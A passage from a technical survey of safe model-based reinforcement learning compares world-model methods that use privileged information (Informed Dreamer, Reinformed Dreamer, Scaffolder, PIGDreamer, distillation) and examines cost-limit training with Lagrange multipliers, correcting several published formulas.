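Lambrechts and colleagues prove that a memory is sufficient for optimal control if the agent can update it step by step and it predicts the next reward and the next privileged information as well as the full history does. This also holds if the memory predicts the next observation instead of the next privileged information. They expect predicting the privileged information to work better because it carries at least as much information about the state as the observation does. The privileged information must include everything in the observation, or the imagined codes could leave out something that the real agent will see. Engineers can guarantee this inclusion by adding the observation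 to the privileged information.

They also warn that the state may contain many variables that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the task. In their experiments, Informed Dreamer learned faster than Dreamer in many environments but did worse in some.

### A loose bound and a second encoder

In the Reinformed Dreamer paper, Lambrechts and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. Ideally, training would maximise the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded rewards and privileged information. Computing this would require averaging over all possible codes, so training maximises a lower bound instead. The gap between the two is the divergence between the codes that the encoder produces and the codes that would best explain the data. In Dreamer, the encoder receives the observation that the decoder must reproduce, so this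 gap can become small. In Informed Dreamer, the encoder receives only $o_t$, but the decoder must reproduce $i_t$, so training can't close the gap if $i_t$ contains something that $o_t$ doesn't reveal.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a hazard is three metres to the left or to the right of the robot, with equal probability, and the observation gives no clue. The decoder outputs a position with a fixed standard deviation of one metre, similar to the fixed-variance decoders that these systems use. Leaving out a constant, the objective gives these scores:

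| Position that the decoder outputs | Encoder that chooses the code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle | Either; the code carries no information | −4.5 |
| Left or right, depending on the code | Sees only the observation | −9 |
| Left or right, depending on the code | Sees the hazard's position | −0.69 |

The last two rows show the same model, whose true log-likelihood is −0.69. But Informed Dreamer's encoder has to guess which side the hazard is on, and every wrong guess puts it six metres from its real position. Training therefore leads to the model in the first row, which places the hazard in the middle, although it is always on one side or the other.

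Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that Informed Dreamer doesn't benefit from privileged information that reveals more about the state than the observation does. They suggest it may benefit when the privileged information contains less irrelevant detail. The first conclusion seems too strong, because predicting even an average position requires the memory to keep whatever evidence the history contains about it.

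Reinformed Dreamer adds a privileged encoder, which computes a code $\tilde e_t$ from $m_t$ and $i_t$. Its objective has four parts:

- The decoders predict the reward and the privileged information from $\tilde e_t$.
- A KL term pulls the privileged encoder and the dynamics predictor toward each other.
- A second KL term does the same for the ordinary encoder and the dynamics predictor, so the privileged encoder guides the ordinary one indirectly.
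- An optional term makes the same decoders work with the ordinary encoder's codes as well.

The optional term brings back some of the blur. In the example, with equal weights, the shared decoder would place the hazard 1.5 metres to either side instead of 3, because it must also fit codes that are wrong half the time.

The training procedure largely prevents the actor from learning to rely on the hazard it sees in imagination, because the memory is always built from the ordinary encoder's codes and only the current prediction uses the privileged one. If the ordinary code contains a random guess about which side the hazard is on, the model learns that this guess doesn't predict where the hazard will be at the next step. An actor that dodges the hazard in its current code therefore still collides half the time in imagination, as it would in reality.

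This preserves the average cost but can distort the tail of the cost distribution. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a robot that can't detect collisions walks on the left for two steps. In reality, it collides twice or not at all, with equal probability. In imagination, the model redraws the hazard's side at each step, so two collisions occur in only a quarter of cases. A cost critic that measures tail risk would underestimate the danger.

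Lambrechts and colleagues compared the algorithms on three groups of tasks, with five seeds and one million training steps each. In the Mountain Hike tasks, the agent measures its altitude with noise, and the training data contain its exact position and orientation. In Pop Gym, a set of memory tasks, the training data contain the full state. In Velocity Control, the agent observes how fast its joints move but not where they are. Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both Dreamer and Informed Dreamer in all but four environments. It also matched or beat Scaffolder, which uses two world models and needs more computation, in all but four. The results show better learning under partial observability, but they don't directly support any claim about safety because none of the tasks has a cost limit.

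### Two models with nested imagination

*Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Scaffolder, which, unlike these two algorithms, gives the critic hidden information by using a second world model. The ordinary model encodes the agent's observations into a latent state $x^-_t$. The privileged model encodes the same observations and the extra sensor data into its own latent state $x^+_t$. Each model learns to predict its own inputs, the rewards and the end of the episode.

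During imagination, only the privileged model predicts the future. The ordinary model then has to work out what the agent would perceive in that future:

1. The actor chooses an action $a_t$ from $x^-_t$.
2. The privileged model predicts $x^+_{t+1}$ from $x^+_t$ and $a_t$.
3. A network called the transdecoder converts $x^+_{t+1}$ into an observation $\hat o_{t+1}$.
4. The ordinary model processes $\hat o_{t+1}$ as if it were real and produces $x^-_{t+1}$.

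Hu and colleagues call this nested latent imagination. The reward comes from $x^+$, and the critic $V(x^-_t, x^+_t)$ receives both latent states. This is the world-model counterpart of the memory-state critic, with $x^-_t$ as the actor's memory. The extra sensors don't have to reveal the full state, because the privileged model is recurrent and $x^+_t$ keeps its own record of the history.

The privileged model's input includes the agent's own observations, which matters when the agent's sensors are unreliable. If a camera misses one hazard in ten, $x^+$ can represent both the hazard and that the camera missed it, so the transdecoder can produce the image without the hazard. A privileged model that received only the true state would have no information about whether the camera had missed the hazard, and its transdecoder would tend to produce an image with a faint hazard every time.

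Scaffolder also trains the ordinary latent state to predict the privileged data, as Informed Dreamer does, and trains a second actor that sees $x^+$ and collects half of the training episodes. This actor usually improves faster and reaches parts of the task that the deployable actor can't reach yet. The deployable actor learns from the second actor's episodes but never imitates its actions, so the door problem of imitation doesn't arise. In a safety task, an actor that sees the hazards should also cause less damage while exploring. But it rarely runs into them, so most examples of hazard contact have to come from the deployable actor's half of the data.

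Hu and colleagues tested Scaffolder on ten simulated robot tasks. For example, cameras help train a blind robot to jump hurdles, and touch sensors help train a robotic hand. Scaffolder often performed about as well as policies that kept the extra sensors after training. In those tasks, the deployed agent must have been able to infer most of the missing information or manage without it, but in the two-door problem it can do neither.

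### Two models side by side

PIGDreamer also has two models, but it runs them in parallel. In the notation used for Scaffolder, and with a hat for predictions made before new data arrive, its models are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad & \hat x^-_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x^-_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), & x^-_t &\sim q(\cdot \mid \hat x^-_t, o_t), \\
\text{privileged:}\quad & \hat x^+_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x^+_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), & x^+_t &\sim q(\cdot \mid \hat x^+_t, i_t), \\
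\text{oracle:}\quad & & x^*_t &\sim q(\cdot \mid \hat x^-_t, o_t, i_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The oracle representation $x^*_t$ exists only during training. It starts from the ordinary model's prediction but sees the observation and the privileged information. The total loss adds up four parts:

| Loss | What it trains |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | The predictions $\hat x^-_t$ and $\hat x^+_t$ to match the states computed from real data |
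| Alignment | The ordinary state $x^-_t$ and the oracle state $x^*_t$ to match each other |
| Reconstruction | $x^*_t$ to reproduce both the observation and the privileged information, and $x^+_t$ to reproduce the privileged information |
| Prediction | The reward and cost predictors, which also receive privileged inputs |

Huang and colleagues describe the inputs of the reward and cost predictors inconsistently, as $x^*$ and $x^+$ in the text but as $x^*$ and $x^-$ in the equations. During imagination, there are no new data to compute $x^*$ from, so the aligned state $x^-$ presumably replaces it.

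Imagination starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 steps. At each step, the actor chooses an action based on $x^-_t$, both models predict their own next state from that action, and the predictors supply the reward and the cost. The reward and cost critics both receive $x^-_t$ and $x^+_t$. No model has to decode an observation and process it again, which saves much of the computation in nested imagination.

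The privileged signals differ between tasks. For a quadrotor that flies using a 64 by 64 pixel camera image, they include the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, the drone's velocity, acceleration and orientation, and its last three actions. Only some of these are strictly hidden, since the agent knows its own past actions and many drones could measure their acceleration in flight. The hazard positions matter most for a cost critic.

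### When the two models imagine different hazards

Running the models in parallel takes less compute, but the two models may then predict conflicting states, a risk that nested imagination avoids. In the published equations, each model predicts its next state from its own previous state and the shared action, and nothing makes the two random samples agree. If the implementation draws the samples independently, as the equations suggest, the actor may see a hazard in one place while the privileged model predicts it in another.

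Suppose a robot turns a corner into a corridor with two lanes. A hazard blocks either the left or the right lane, with probability 1/2 each, and the camera shows which one as soon as the robot has turned. A collision has a cost of 1, and the simulated cost depends on where the privileged model puts the hazard.

| Policy | Real cost | Nested imagination | Parallel imagination, independent samples |
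|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lane that looks free | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always takes the left lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the lane that looks blocked | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The careful policy never collides in reality, but it collides in half of the parallel rollouts because the lane that looks free is blocked in the other model. All three policies therefore appear equally dangerous, and the actor gets no signal to check which lane is free. If there is a safe detour and the cost limit is 0.1, the actor will learn to enter the corridor only one time in five, although it could enter safely every time.

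Partial agreement reduces the error. If the models put the hazard in the same lane in a fraction $c$ of rollouts, the careful policy's imagined cost is $1-c$. This cost satisfies a limit of 0.1 only if $c$ is at least 0.9.

The problem affects only what the agent finds out during a rollout. Both models start from the same recorded moment, which includes the hazards the agent has already seen, and the shared action should keep the robot's own movements roughly consistent between them. If the privileged model's inputs include hazard positions, it also has the hazards around the corner from the start, while the ordinary model has to generate them as they come into view. Their predictions are therefore most likely to differ on newly visible hazards, which are the ones the robot most needs to react to.

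It is hard to know in advance how the cost predictor will behave after a disagreement. Its two inputs always describe the same situation in recorded data, but in imagination they may describe different ones, and the output then depends on which input the network happened to rely on. If it relied mainly on $x^-$, the careful policy would look safe after all, but the privileged model would contribute little.

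Engineers can measure the disagreement with two decoders that PIGDreamer already has. One learns to reconstruct the privileged information from the oracle state, and the other from $x^+$. The first can also be applied to $x^-$, because training aligns $x^-$ with the oracle state. Running both decoders on imagined states shows how often they put a hazard in different places. The comparison should include only hazards that would be in the camera's view, because the ordinary model can't be expected to locate the others. Repeating the measurement on recorded data shows how much of the disagreement comes from the decoders alone.

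Huang and colleagues compared the two procedures inside PIGDreamer on three tasks in which a simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards:

| Task | Nested: reward | Nested: cost | Parallel: reward | Parallel: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 10.79 | 0.41 | 13.59 | 0.73 |
| CarGoal1 | 14.79 | 0.64 | 17.32 | 0.43 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 13.99 | 1.57 | 11.38 | 0.83 |

Parallel imagination earned more reward on two tasks and less on the third, and all costs were below the limit of 2. Any inconsistency between the models was evidently not severe enough to ruin training here. But the comparison doesn't report the spread between runs, and other tables in the same paper list rewards of 10.99 and 18.2 for PIGDreamer on RacecarGoal1, so differences of two or three points could easily be noise. These tasks may also be a weak test, because the hazards are fixed and in the open, and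 the robot sees most of them well before it reaches them. A corridor with blind corners would test the two procedures more directly.

### What the extra models cost

The table shows how much longer each method took to train than its baseline, which doesn't use privileged information. The first two columns come from Huang and colleagues, who used SafeDreamer as the baseline on two sets of simulated safety tasks, Guard and Safety-Gymnasium. The other columns come from Lambrechts and colleagues' Reinformed Dreamer experiments, which used Dreamer as the baseline.

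| Method | Guard | Safety-Gymnasium | Mountain Hike | Pop Gym | Velocity Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Dreamer | +10% | +6% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinformed Dreamer | – | – | +20% | +22% | +18% |
| PIGDreamer | +28% | +22% | – | – | – |
| Scaffolder | +69% | +75% | +82% | +88% | +117% |

In Velocity Control, a million steps took 10.2 hours with Dreamer, 12.0 with Reinformed Dreamer and 22.1 with Scaffolder. PIGDreamer's extra time ranged from 14% to 41% across the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

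These figures don't show how much training time nested imagination adds by itself, because Scaffolder also trains a second actor for exploration. Huang and colleagues' comparison of the two procedures lists rewards and costs but no training times. An engineer who worries about inconsistent rollouts could use nested imagination without the exploring actor, which would probably take less training time than the full Scaffolder method. In practice, both of Hu and colleagues' models first compress observations into small embeddings, and predicting such an embedding is much easier than generating a whole image.

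### Aligning the actor's latent state

A privileged critic scores the actor's actions more accurately. PIGDreamer's alignment loss instead changes the latent state from which the actor chooses its actions. In Huang and colleagues' ablation, most of the gain came from the alignment loss.

The alignment loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(x^*_t \,\big\|\, \mathrm{sg}(x^-_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(x^*_t)\,\big\|\, x^-_t\big).$$

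Here the states stand for their probability distributions, and sg is a stop-gradient, which holds its argument fixed. The first term moves the oracle state toward the ordinary one, and the second moves the ordinary state toward the oracle. Huang and colleagues list weights of 0.1 and 0.5. If these are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in that order, the ordinary state moves more than the oracle state.

Alignment helps when the history contains the information but the encoder would take a long time to learn to extract it. For example, a distant hazard may cover only a few pixels and so have little effect on the image reconstruction loss. The oracle state includes the hazard's position from the start, which gives the encoder a direct target. After training, the encoder can locate the hazard from the image alone.

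When the observations don't reveal the hazard, the second term leads to an average. In the two-door problem, the oracle state could use one code for "left" and another for "right". The ordinary state can at best give each code a probability of 1/2, which is the agent's belief. A divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ remains, and further training can reduce it only by removing information about the hazard from the oracle state. The first term encourages this removal, but the privileged model keeps its own state $x^+$, so the critic can still use the hazard's location.

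Huang and colleagues argue that their approach is more robust than predicting the privileged information directly from $x^-$, as Informed Dreamer and Scaffolder do, when that information contains much more than the observations. The earlier example partly supports this. With a hazard three metres to either side, direct prediction leaves an error of 4.5 that the model can't remove, and this error grows with the distance. The alignment error stays at 0.69 because it depends on the agent's uncertainty, not the distance. However, alignment doesn't give the actor any information that isn't already in its history.

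Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, use a similar idea for a robotic hand that rotates objects. Their algorithm has no world model. During training in simulation, the critic's encoder receives privileged facts about the object, and the actor's encoder learns to produce the same latent vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \big\| E(o_t) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\hat E(i_t)\big)\big\|.$$

Alignment updates only the actor's encoder, so it can't make the critic's encoder lose information. With the squared version of this loss, the best output for an uncertain situation is the mean of the possible vectors. If +1 stands for a hazard on the left and −1 for one on the right, the actor receives 0, which may look like a hazard in the middle. The belief from PIGDreamer's loss keeps the two possibilities separate.

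This difference matters most if the actor can't adapt. In simulation, Chen and colleagues train the actor with its own encoder, so the actor can learn what an uncertain vector means. Simulators model touch poorly, so they add a second step for the real robot. Cameras track the object, a policy that sees the object's position controls the hand, and a new encoder learns to reproduce that policy's latent vectors from touch and joint sensors. At deployment, this encoder replaces the original one while the policy stays the same. If touch doesn't reveal what the cameras showed, the new encoder has the usual problem of imitating a teacher that sees more than it does, and the policy receives vectors that it never learned to handle.

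Their measurements show how much depends on the sensors. They trained a decoder to recover the object's orientation from the actor's latent vector:

| Sensors | Error in absolute orientation | Error in change of orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Joints only | 0.43 radians (25°) | 0.95 radians (54°) |
| Joints and touch | 0.21 radians (12°) | 0.26 radians (15°) |

When the object slips, its orientation changes but the fingers keep moving normally, so the joint sensors barely register the slip. Adding touch sensing fixed this, but training longer on the same target wouldn't. Chen and colleagues therefore say their method is limited by how much the privileged and deployable sensors overlap, and they advise choosing privileged sensors that the deployed ones can match.

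When engineers chose the critic's signals for a safety task, they used a model to predict the hazard's position from the agent's history. They can reuse that model here. If its error on new episodes is small, alignment can teach the encoder to find the hazard. If the error stays large with more data and a larger network, the observations probably don't contain the position, and only the critic can use the position.

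### Copying another model's dynamics

Distillation extends alignment to the whole world model. Engineers train a teacher model with privileged information, then train a student model to match the teacher's latent states and predictions. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes TWIST, a 2023 method that trains the teacher on the simulator's state and the student on images, using matched pairs of states and images. The student doesn't copy the teacher's actions.

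Copying the teacher's dynamics can still fail for the same reason as copying its actions. In the teacher's model, a hazard moves through known positions. An agent that sees only images sometimes loses sight of the hazard and becomes uncertain where it is. Huang and colleagues object that forcing the student to follow the teacher's transitions may therefore remove features the student needs. The student has to represent its own uncertainty, which it can't learn from a teacher that sees everything.

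Khanzada and Kwon avoid this problem by giving both models the same input, a top-down image of the road. Only the teacher's reward is privileged. The simulator computes it from facts such as the distance to the lane centre and the time to a collision, while the student earns 1 for a completed drive and 0 otherwise. Both use a Dreamer-style model. With memory $m$ and superscripts $T$ and $S$ for teacher and student, the student's additional loss for encoding observations is

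$$\big\|m^S_t - m^T_t\big\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q^T(e_t)\,\big\|\,q^S(e_t)\big),$$

and a second loss of the same form applies to the predictions made before the observation arrives. The teacher's model stays fixed. The student trains its own actor and critic on its own reward.

A reward computed from the true state is a privileged signal, and a model that predicts it must retain the information that determines it. In this respect, the teacher resembles an Informed Dreamer whose only privileged signal is one number, the reward.

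Khanzada and Kwon tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with three seeds. On new lane-following routes, the student completed 49.5% of drives, compared with 40.3% for the teacher and 1.2% for an agent trained only on the student's reward. On new overtaking routes, the student succeeded in 6.2% of attempts and the teacher in 0.23%. The researchers describe this as a 27-fold improvement, but the student still failed in more than 90% of attempts. On the overtaking routes used for training, both succeeded in over 93% of attempts, but the student had 6.1 collisions per kilometre and the teacher had 2.9.

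The study shows that dynamics learned with one reward can help an agent that pursues another. This could be useful if engineers change the reward or the cost limit after training a good model. The study provides little evidence about hidden hazards, because the top-down image shows most of the scene to both agents.

### Choosing a design

One model is usually enough when the history reveals most of the privileged signal, because a better latent state then gives the actor most of the information it needs. If the signal stays hidden, predicting it or aligning to it adds little, and the remaining benefit comes from giving it to the critic. That requires a second model, and the choice between parallel and nested imagination depends on how often hazards come into view during a rollout.

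Most of these methods need privileged data only in the recorded episodes, so extra sensors in a laboratory can replace a simulator. Scaffolder's exploring actor also needs this data live, whenever it acts.

| Privileged data available | Extra training time | What the observations reveal | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|
| In recorded episodes | Almost none | Nearly all of the signal | Informed Dreamer |
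| In recorded episodes | About 20% | Most of the signal, with some uncertainty | Reinformed Dreamer |
| In recorded episodes | 20–30% | Part of the signal; new hazards rarely appear during a rollout | PIGDreamer |
| In recorded episodes | Probably between PIGDreamer and Scaffolder | Part of the signal; new hazards often appear during a rollout | Two models with nested imagination |
| Live during exploration as well | 70–120% | Part of the signal, and the deployable actor explores poorly | Scaffolder |
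| In a teacher model that already exists, with matched observations | One student training run | Nearly all of what the teacher sees | Distillation |

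## Training the policy under a cost limit

PIGDreamer's training loop uses two world models, two privileged critics, an actor without privileged inputs and a Lagrange multiplier. Several formulas in the paper need correcting before they can be implemented. As before, $x^-$ is the ordinary model's latent state and $x^+$ is the privileged model's.

### The loop

1. Run the actor in the environment. Store every observation, action, reward and cost, together with the privileged information. The actor may use only $x^-$, which the ordinary model computes from observations and past actions.
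2. Train both world models on stored sequences. This step may use everything in the recording.
3. Imagine trajectories from stored moments. The actor may use only $x^-$, but the reward and cost predictors may use privileged inputs.
4. Compute the reward and cost returns. This step may use the predicted rewards and costs, and the critics' values for $x^-$ and $x^+$.
5. Train both critics toward these returns. They may use $x^-$ and $x^+$.
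6. Update the actor. Its network receives only $x^-$, and the privileged state may influence the update only through the advantages.
7. Update the multiplier. This step needs only an average cost, from imagined or real episodes, and the limit.

A simple test catches leaks in steps 3 and 6: if engineers replace $x^+$ with random numbers, the actor's action probabilities must not change.

For step 4, PIGDreamer uses SafeDreamer's cost estimate with privileged inputs for the critic. With $w$ for the mixing weight, which earlier formulas called $\lambda$, the cost return is

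$$G^C_t = \hat c_t + \gamma\big((1-w)\,V_C(x^-_{t+1}, x^+_{t+1}) + w\,G^C_{t+1}\big), \qquad G^C_H = V_C(x^-_H, x^+_H).$$

The reward return $G^R_t$ has the same form. Huang and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.997$ and $w = 0.95$. Their printed formula has the return at time $t$ on both sides, but the one on the right should be the return at $t+1$. Taken literally, the formula would count the current reward about 19 times.

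### The augmented Lagrangian

A plain Lagrange multiplier can make a policy swing from one extreme to the other. In the two-door problem, the penalised reward changes at the rate $6 - 0.5\lambda$ with respect to $q$, the probability of taking a door. The best policy always takes a door at $\lambda = 11.9$ and always takes the detour at $\lambda = 12.1$. The correct value, $q = 0.2$, is optimal only at $\lambda = 12$, where every other value of $q$ is equally good.

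PIGDreamer uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term. The same penalty appears in LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm by As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*. Let $J_C$ be the estimated cost of the policy and $\Delta = J_C - d$ its excess over the limit. At gradient step $k$, with multiplier $\lambda_k$ and penalty strength $\mu_k$, the penalty and the new multiplier are

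$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda_k \Delta + \dfrac{\mu_k}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta \ge 0, \\[1ex] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu_k} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu_k \Delta).$$

The derivation adds $(\lambda - \lambda_k)^2 / (2\mu_k)$ to the Lagrangian to keep the new multiplier close to the old one. Minimising over $\lambda \ge 0$ gives the update, and substituting the result back gives $\Psi$. Both papers print $1/\mu_k$ instead of $1/(2\mu_k)$, which would halve the step.

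The slope of $\Psi$ with respect to cost is $\lambda_{k+1}$, so the penalty gets steeper as the excess grows. Suppose $\lambda_k = 12$ and $\mu_k = 20$ in the two-door problem. At $q = 0.4$ the slope is 14, and the penalised reward falls with $q$ at a rate of 1. At $q = 0$ the slope is 10, and the penalised reward rises with $q$ at the same rate. Training therefore moves $q$ toward 0.2 from both sides.

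Here is one update with invented numbers. The limit is 1.41, the estimated cost 1.91, the multiplier 0.30 and the penalty strength 0.20:

$$\Delta = 0.50, \qquad \Psi = 0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.10 \times 0.50^2 = 0.175, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.40.$$

If the actor then brings the cost down to 1.01, the excess is −0.40 and the next update lowers the multiplier to 0.32. Four more updates at that cost bring the multiplier to zero. The cost then has no influence on the actor until the estimate exceeds the limit again.

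The penalty strength $\mu$ determines how quickly all this happens, but the published values are hard to reconcile. LAMBDA's table of settings gives an initial $\mu$ of $5 \times 10^{-9}$, while the formula in the SafeDreamer paper keeps $\mu$ at 1 or above. Anyone who reuses either program should log $\mu_k$ to check its actual values.

### The actor's loss

The PIGDreamer paper prints the actor's loss as

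$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(G^R_t\big) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x^-_t)\big] - \Psi\big(G^C_t, \lambda_k, \mu_k\big),$$

where H is the entropy, which rewards varied behaviour, and $\eta$ is its weight. The minus sign in front presumably applies to all three terms. The larger problem is the stop-gradient on the reward return, which prevents the reward from training the actor. The SafeDreamer paper prints the same loss with a stop-gradient on the cost return as well, which leaves only the entropy.

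The policy gradient from the earlier sections, also called a score-function gradient, needs the action's log-probability as a factor. With that factor restored, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x^-_t)\; \mathrm{sg}\big(A^R_t - \lambda_{k+1} A^C_t\big) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x^-_t)\big] \Big],$$

with $A^R_t = G^R_t - V_R(x^-_t, x^+_t)$ and $A^C_t = G^C_t - V_C(x^-_t, x^+_t)$. The weight on the cost advantage is $\lambda_{k+1}$ because that is the slope of $\Psi$. LAMBDA takes another route. It differentiates the returns through the world model back to the actions, which needs no log-probability but rules out a stop-gradient on the returns.

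The printed loss also applies $\Psi$ to the return of each imagined state, although the limit is on the average return. Suppose the return is 10 in 5% of states and 0 in the rest. The mean of 0.5 is well under a limit of 1.41, but each dangerous state exceeds the limit by 8.59 and would still incur a large penalty. A privileged critic separates dangerous states from safe ones more sharply, so the size of this effect would depend on the critic's inputs. As and colleagues average the cost values over the imagined steps before applying $\Psi$, which is correct for a limit on the mean.

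### Episode limits and discounted limits

Safety benchmarks usually add up the costs of a whole episode without discounting, whereas $G^C$ is discounted. If an episode has $N$ decisions and costs are evenly spread, an episode limit $d_{\text{ep}}$ corresponds to

$$d_\gamma = d_{\text{ep}}\, \frac{1-\gamma^N}{N(1-\gamma)}.$$

PIGDreamer's episodes last 1,000 simulator steps, and the agent repeats each action four times, so it makes 250 decisions per episode. With a discount of 0.997 and costs spread evenly over the episode, an episode limit of 2 becomes a discounted limit of $2 \times 0.704 \approx 1.41$. The timing of costs affects the discounted total, which is 2 for two collisions at the very start of an episode but only 0.95 for two at the very end.

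An engineer who wants at most two collisions per episode but enters 2 as the discounted limit allows about 2.8, or more than four if they all come at the end. This error also creates an incentive for the actor to delay collisions, because later ones count less toward the limit.

Even 1.41 is right only for estimates made at the start of an episode. Imagination begins at stored moments from all parts of an episode, and the critic may not know that the episode will end. For a policy with an episode cost of exactly 2, evenly spread, the average estimate could be any of these:

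| What the critic estimates | Discounted cost |
|---|---|
| The whole episode, from its first decision | 1.41 |
| The rest of the episode, averaged over all moments | 0.79 |
| An endless task with the same cost per decision | 2.67 |

The last row applies if the program treats the time limit as an interruption and keeps bootstrapping past it. A limit of 2 would then be too strict, allowing only 1.5 collisions per episode. The PIGDreamer paper gives the limit, the discount and the episode length but no conversion between them. It's easiest to run the current policy and measure the ratio between its average episode cost and the critic's average estimate on the same episodes.

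SafeDreamer contains a different, deliberate mismatch. When its background version updates the actor and the multiplier, it uses the sum of the cost returns over the imagined steps rather than their average. With 15 steps, a limit of 2 on the sum is a limit of 0.13 on the average return. Huang and colleagues found that summing brought the policy closer to zero cost, as one would expect from a limit 15 times stricter.

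As and colleagues limit the cost of each episode to 25 and discount costs separately, by a factor of 0.995. With 500 decisions per episode, the equivalent discounted limit is about 9.2. They advise fine-tuning the cost discount to improve constraint satisfaction. This probably works because changing the discount changes the estimated cost but not the limit, which in effect makes the limit stricter or looser.

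*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) sets a limit on the cost summed over an episode but compares that limit with the discounted future cost. Little future cost remains near the end of an episode, so a robot that has already exceeded the limit can pass the test.

### How a wrong cost estimate reaches the multiplier

Suppose the cost predictor outputs 0.002 per decision in a completely safe state. Over 15 imagined steps, this adds only about 0.02 to a return. But the critic learns from these returns, and its next targets contain its own earlier error, so in an endless task the error grows to $0.002/(1-0.997) \approx 0.67$, nearly half of a limit of 1.41. In the SafeDreamer paper, Huang and colleagues say they used a limit of 2 instead of 0 because the models may predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state.

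Other errors make the estimate too low. SafeDreamer's critics learn the average of $\log(1 + \text{return})$ and then convert it back, which helps with returns of very different sizes. For the earlier example of a 5% chance of a cost of 10, this gives an estimate of $e^{0.05 \ln 11} - 1 \approx 0.13$, though the true mean is 0.5. A privileged critic that can identify the dangerous state avoids this error, because its separate predictions for the dangerous and safe states average to 0.5. So critics of this form do underestimate risk when they lack privileged information, but for a reason unrelated to the theorem in the PIGDreamer paper. A critic that averages the costs themselves avoids the problem even without privileged information.

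Rare collisions also cause a problem for the predictor. The agent's data contain fewer unsafe steps as it improves. To compensate, As and colleagues give those steps more weight in training, which inflates the predicted probability that a step is unsafe. With a weight of 10, a true risk of 1% is predicted as 9.2%. Engineers can undo this with $p = p'/(p' + 10(1-p'))$, where $p'$ is the predictor's output, and should do so before comparing costs with a limit.

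The multiplier can follow either imagined costs or costs measured in real episodes, and the choice determines which of these errors matter.

| Error in the predicted costs | Multiplier follows imagined costs | Multiplier follows real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every cost is half its true size | Accepts twice the allowed cost | Settles at twice its usual value, and the policy meets the limit |
| The same false cost everywhere | The policy becomes too cautious | No effect, because the offset cancels in the advantages |
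| One kind of collision is missing | The policy ignores these collisions | Rises, but punishes only the other kinds |

Updating the multiplier from real costs corrects the strength of the penalty but not its direction. With real costs, the limit needs no conversion, but the costs arrive late and are noisy. If independent collisions average two per episode, for example, a ten-episode average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Imagined costs are available at every gradient step, but they depend on the stored moments where imagination starts, many of which come from older and less careful policies. For a first implementation, it seems better to train the actor on imagined costs, update the multiplier from real ones, and log both.

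SafeDreamer has versions of each kind. Its background version updates the multiplier from imagined costs. One of its planning versions uses real episode costs and a PID controller, which reacts to the current excess, the accumulated past excess and the latest rise in cost. The algorithm as printed accumulates the rises in cost instead of the excess, so the accumulated term can never fall. If the limit is 2 and episode costs alternate between 0 and 4, the average cost meets the limit exactly, but the term grows by 4 every second episode until the multiplier stays at its upper bound. Accumulating the excess, $J_C - d$, fixes this.

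### Constrained world models without privileged critics

SafeDreamer, LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC all learn a latent model from observations, and their critics receive no more information than the actor.

To choose each action, SafeDreamer's planning versions sample 500 action sequences, simulate 15 steps of each, and improve the sampling over six rounds. The planner scales the predicted cost of the 15 steps up to a full episode and keeps the sequences that stay below the limit. If an episode has 1,000 steps, a limit of 2 allows a predicted cost of 0.03 per sequence, so one clearly predicted collision rules a sequence out. The planner selects for high reward among the remaining sequences, or for the lowest cost if too few remain. It needs its models and any critics at deployment, so it can't rely on a privileged critic. The background version doesn't have this restriction because only its actor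 makes decisions.

LAMBDA addresses the risk that a policy learns to exploit errors in its world model. It samples five plausible versions of the model's parameters and generates trajectories with each. It uses the highest of the five reward estimates to encourage exploration and the highest of the five cost estimates to keep the policy cautious. This protects against errors on which the five versions disagree, but not against a hazard that all five miss.

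Safe-SLAC (Hogewind et al., 2022) adds a Lagrange multiplier to an algorithm that learns a latent representation of camera images. According to the SafeDreamer paper, it does not use the latent model to plan or to train the policy in imagination.

Two successors from 2026 extend these ideas to harder tasks. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm to follow natural-language instructions inside a video-generating world model. It has no value critic, so the policy learns by comparing each of 16 imagined trajectories for a situation with the rest of the group. The cost of a trajectory is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, with a budget of 0.2. Three steps of certain contact, with no risk at the other steps, give a cost of only 0.19, so this budget is quite different from a limit on collisions. The multiplier adjusts to imagined costs, and the world model and contact predictor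 learn from a fixed set of recordings, so no new real costs can correct the multiplier during training.

Gorbov and colleagues use one policy to set nearby subgoals and another to reach them. They first tried adding up the costs along each imagined path, but training was less stable and less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients and to prediction errors that build up along the path. Their method instead checks one randomly chosen imagined step at a time.

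### A penalty without a multiplier

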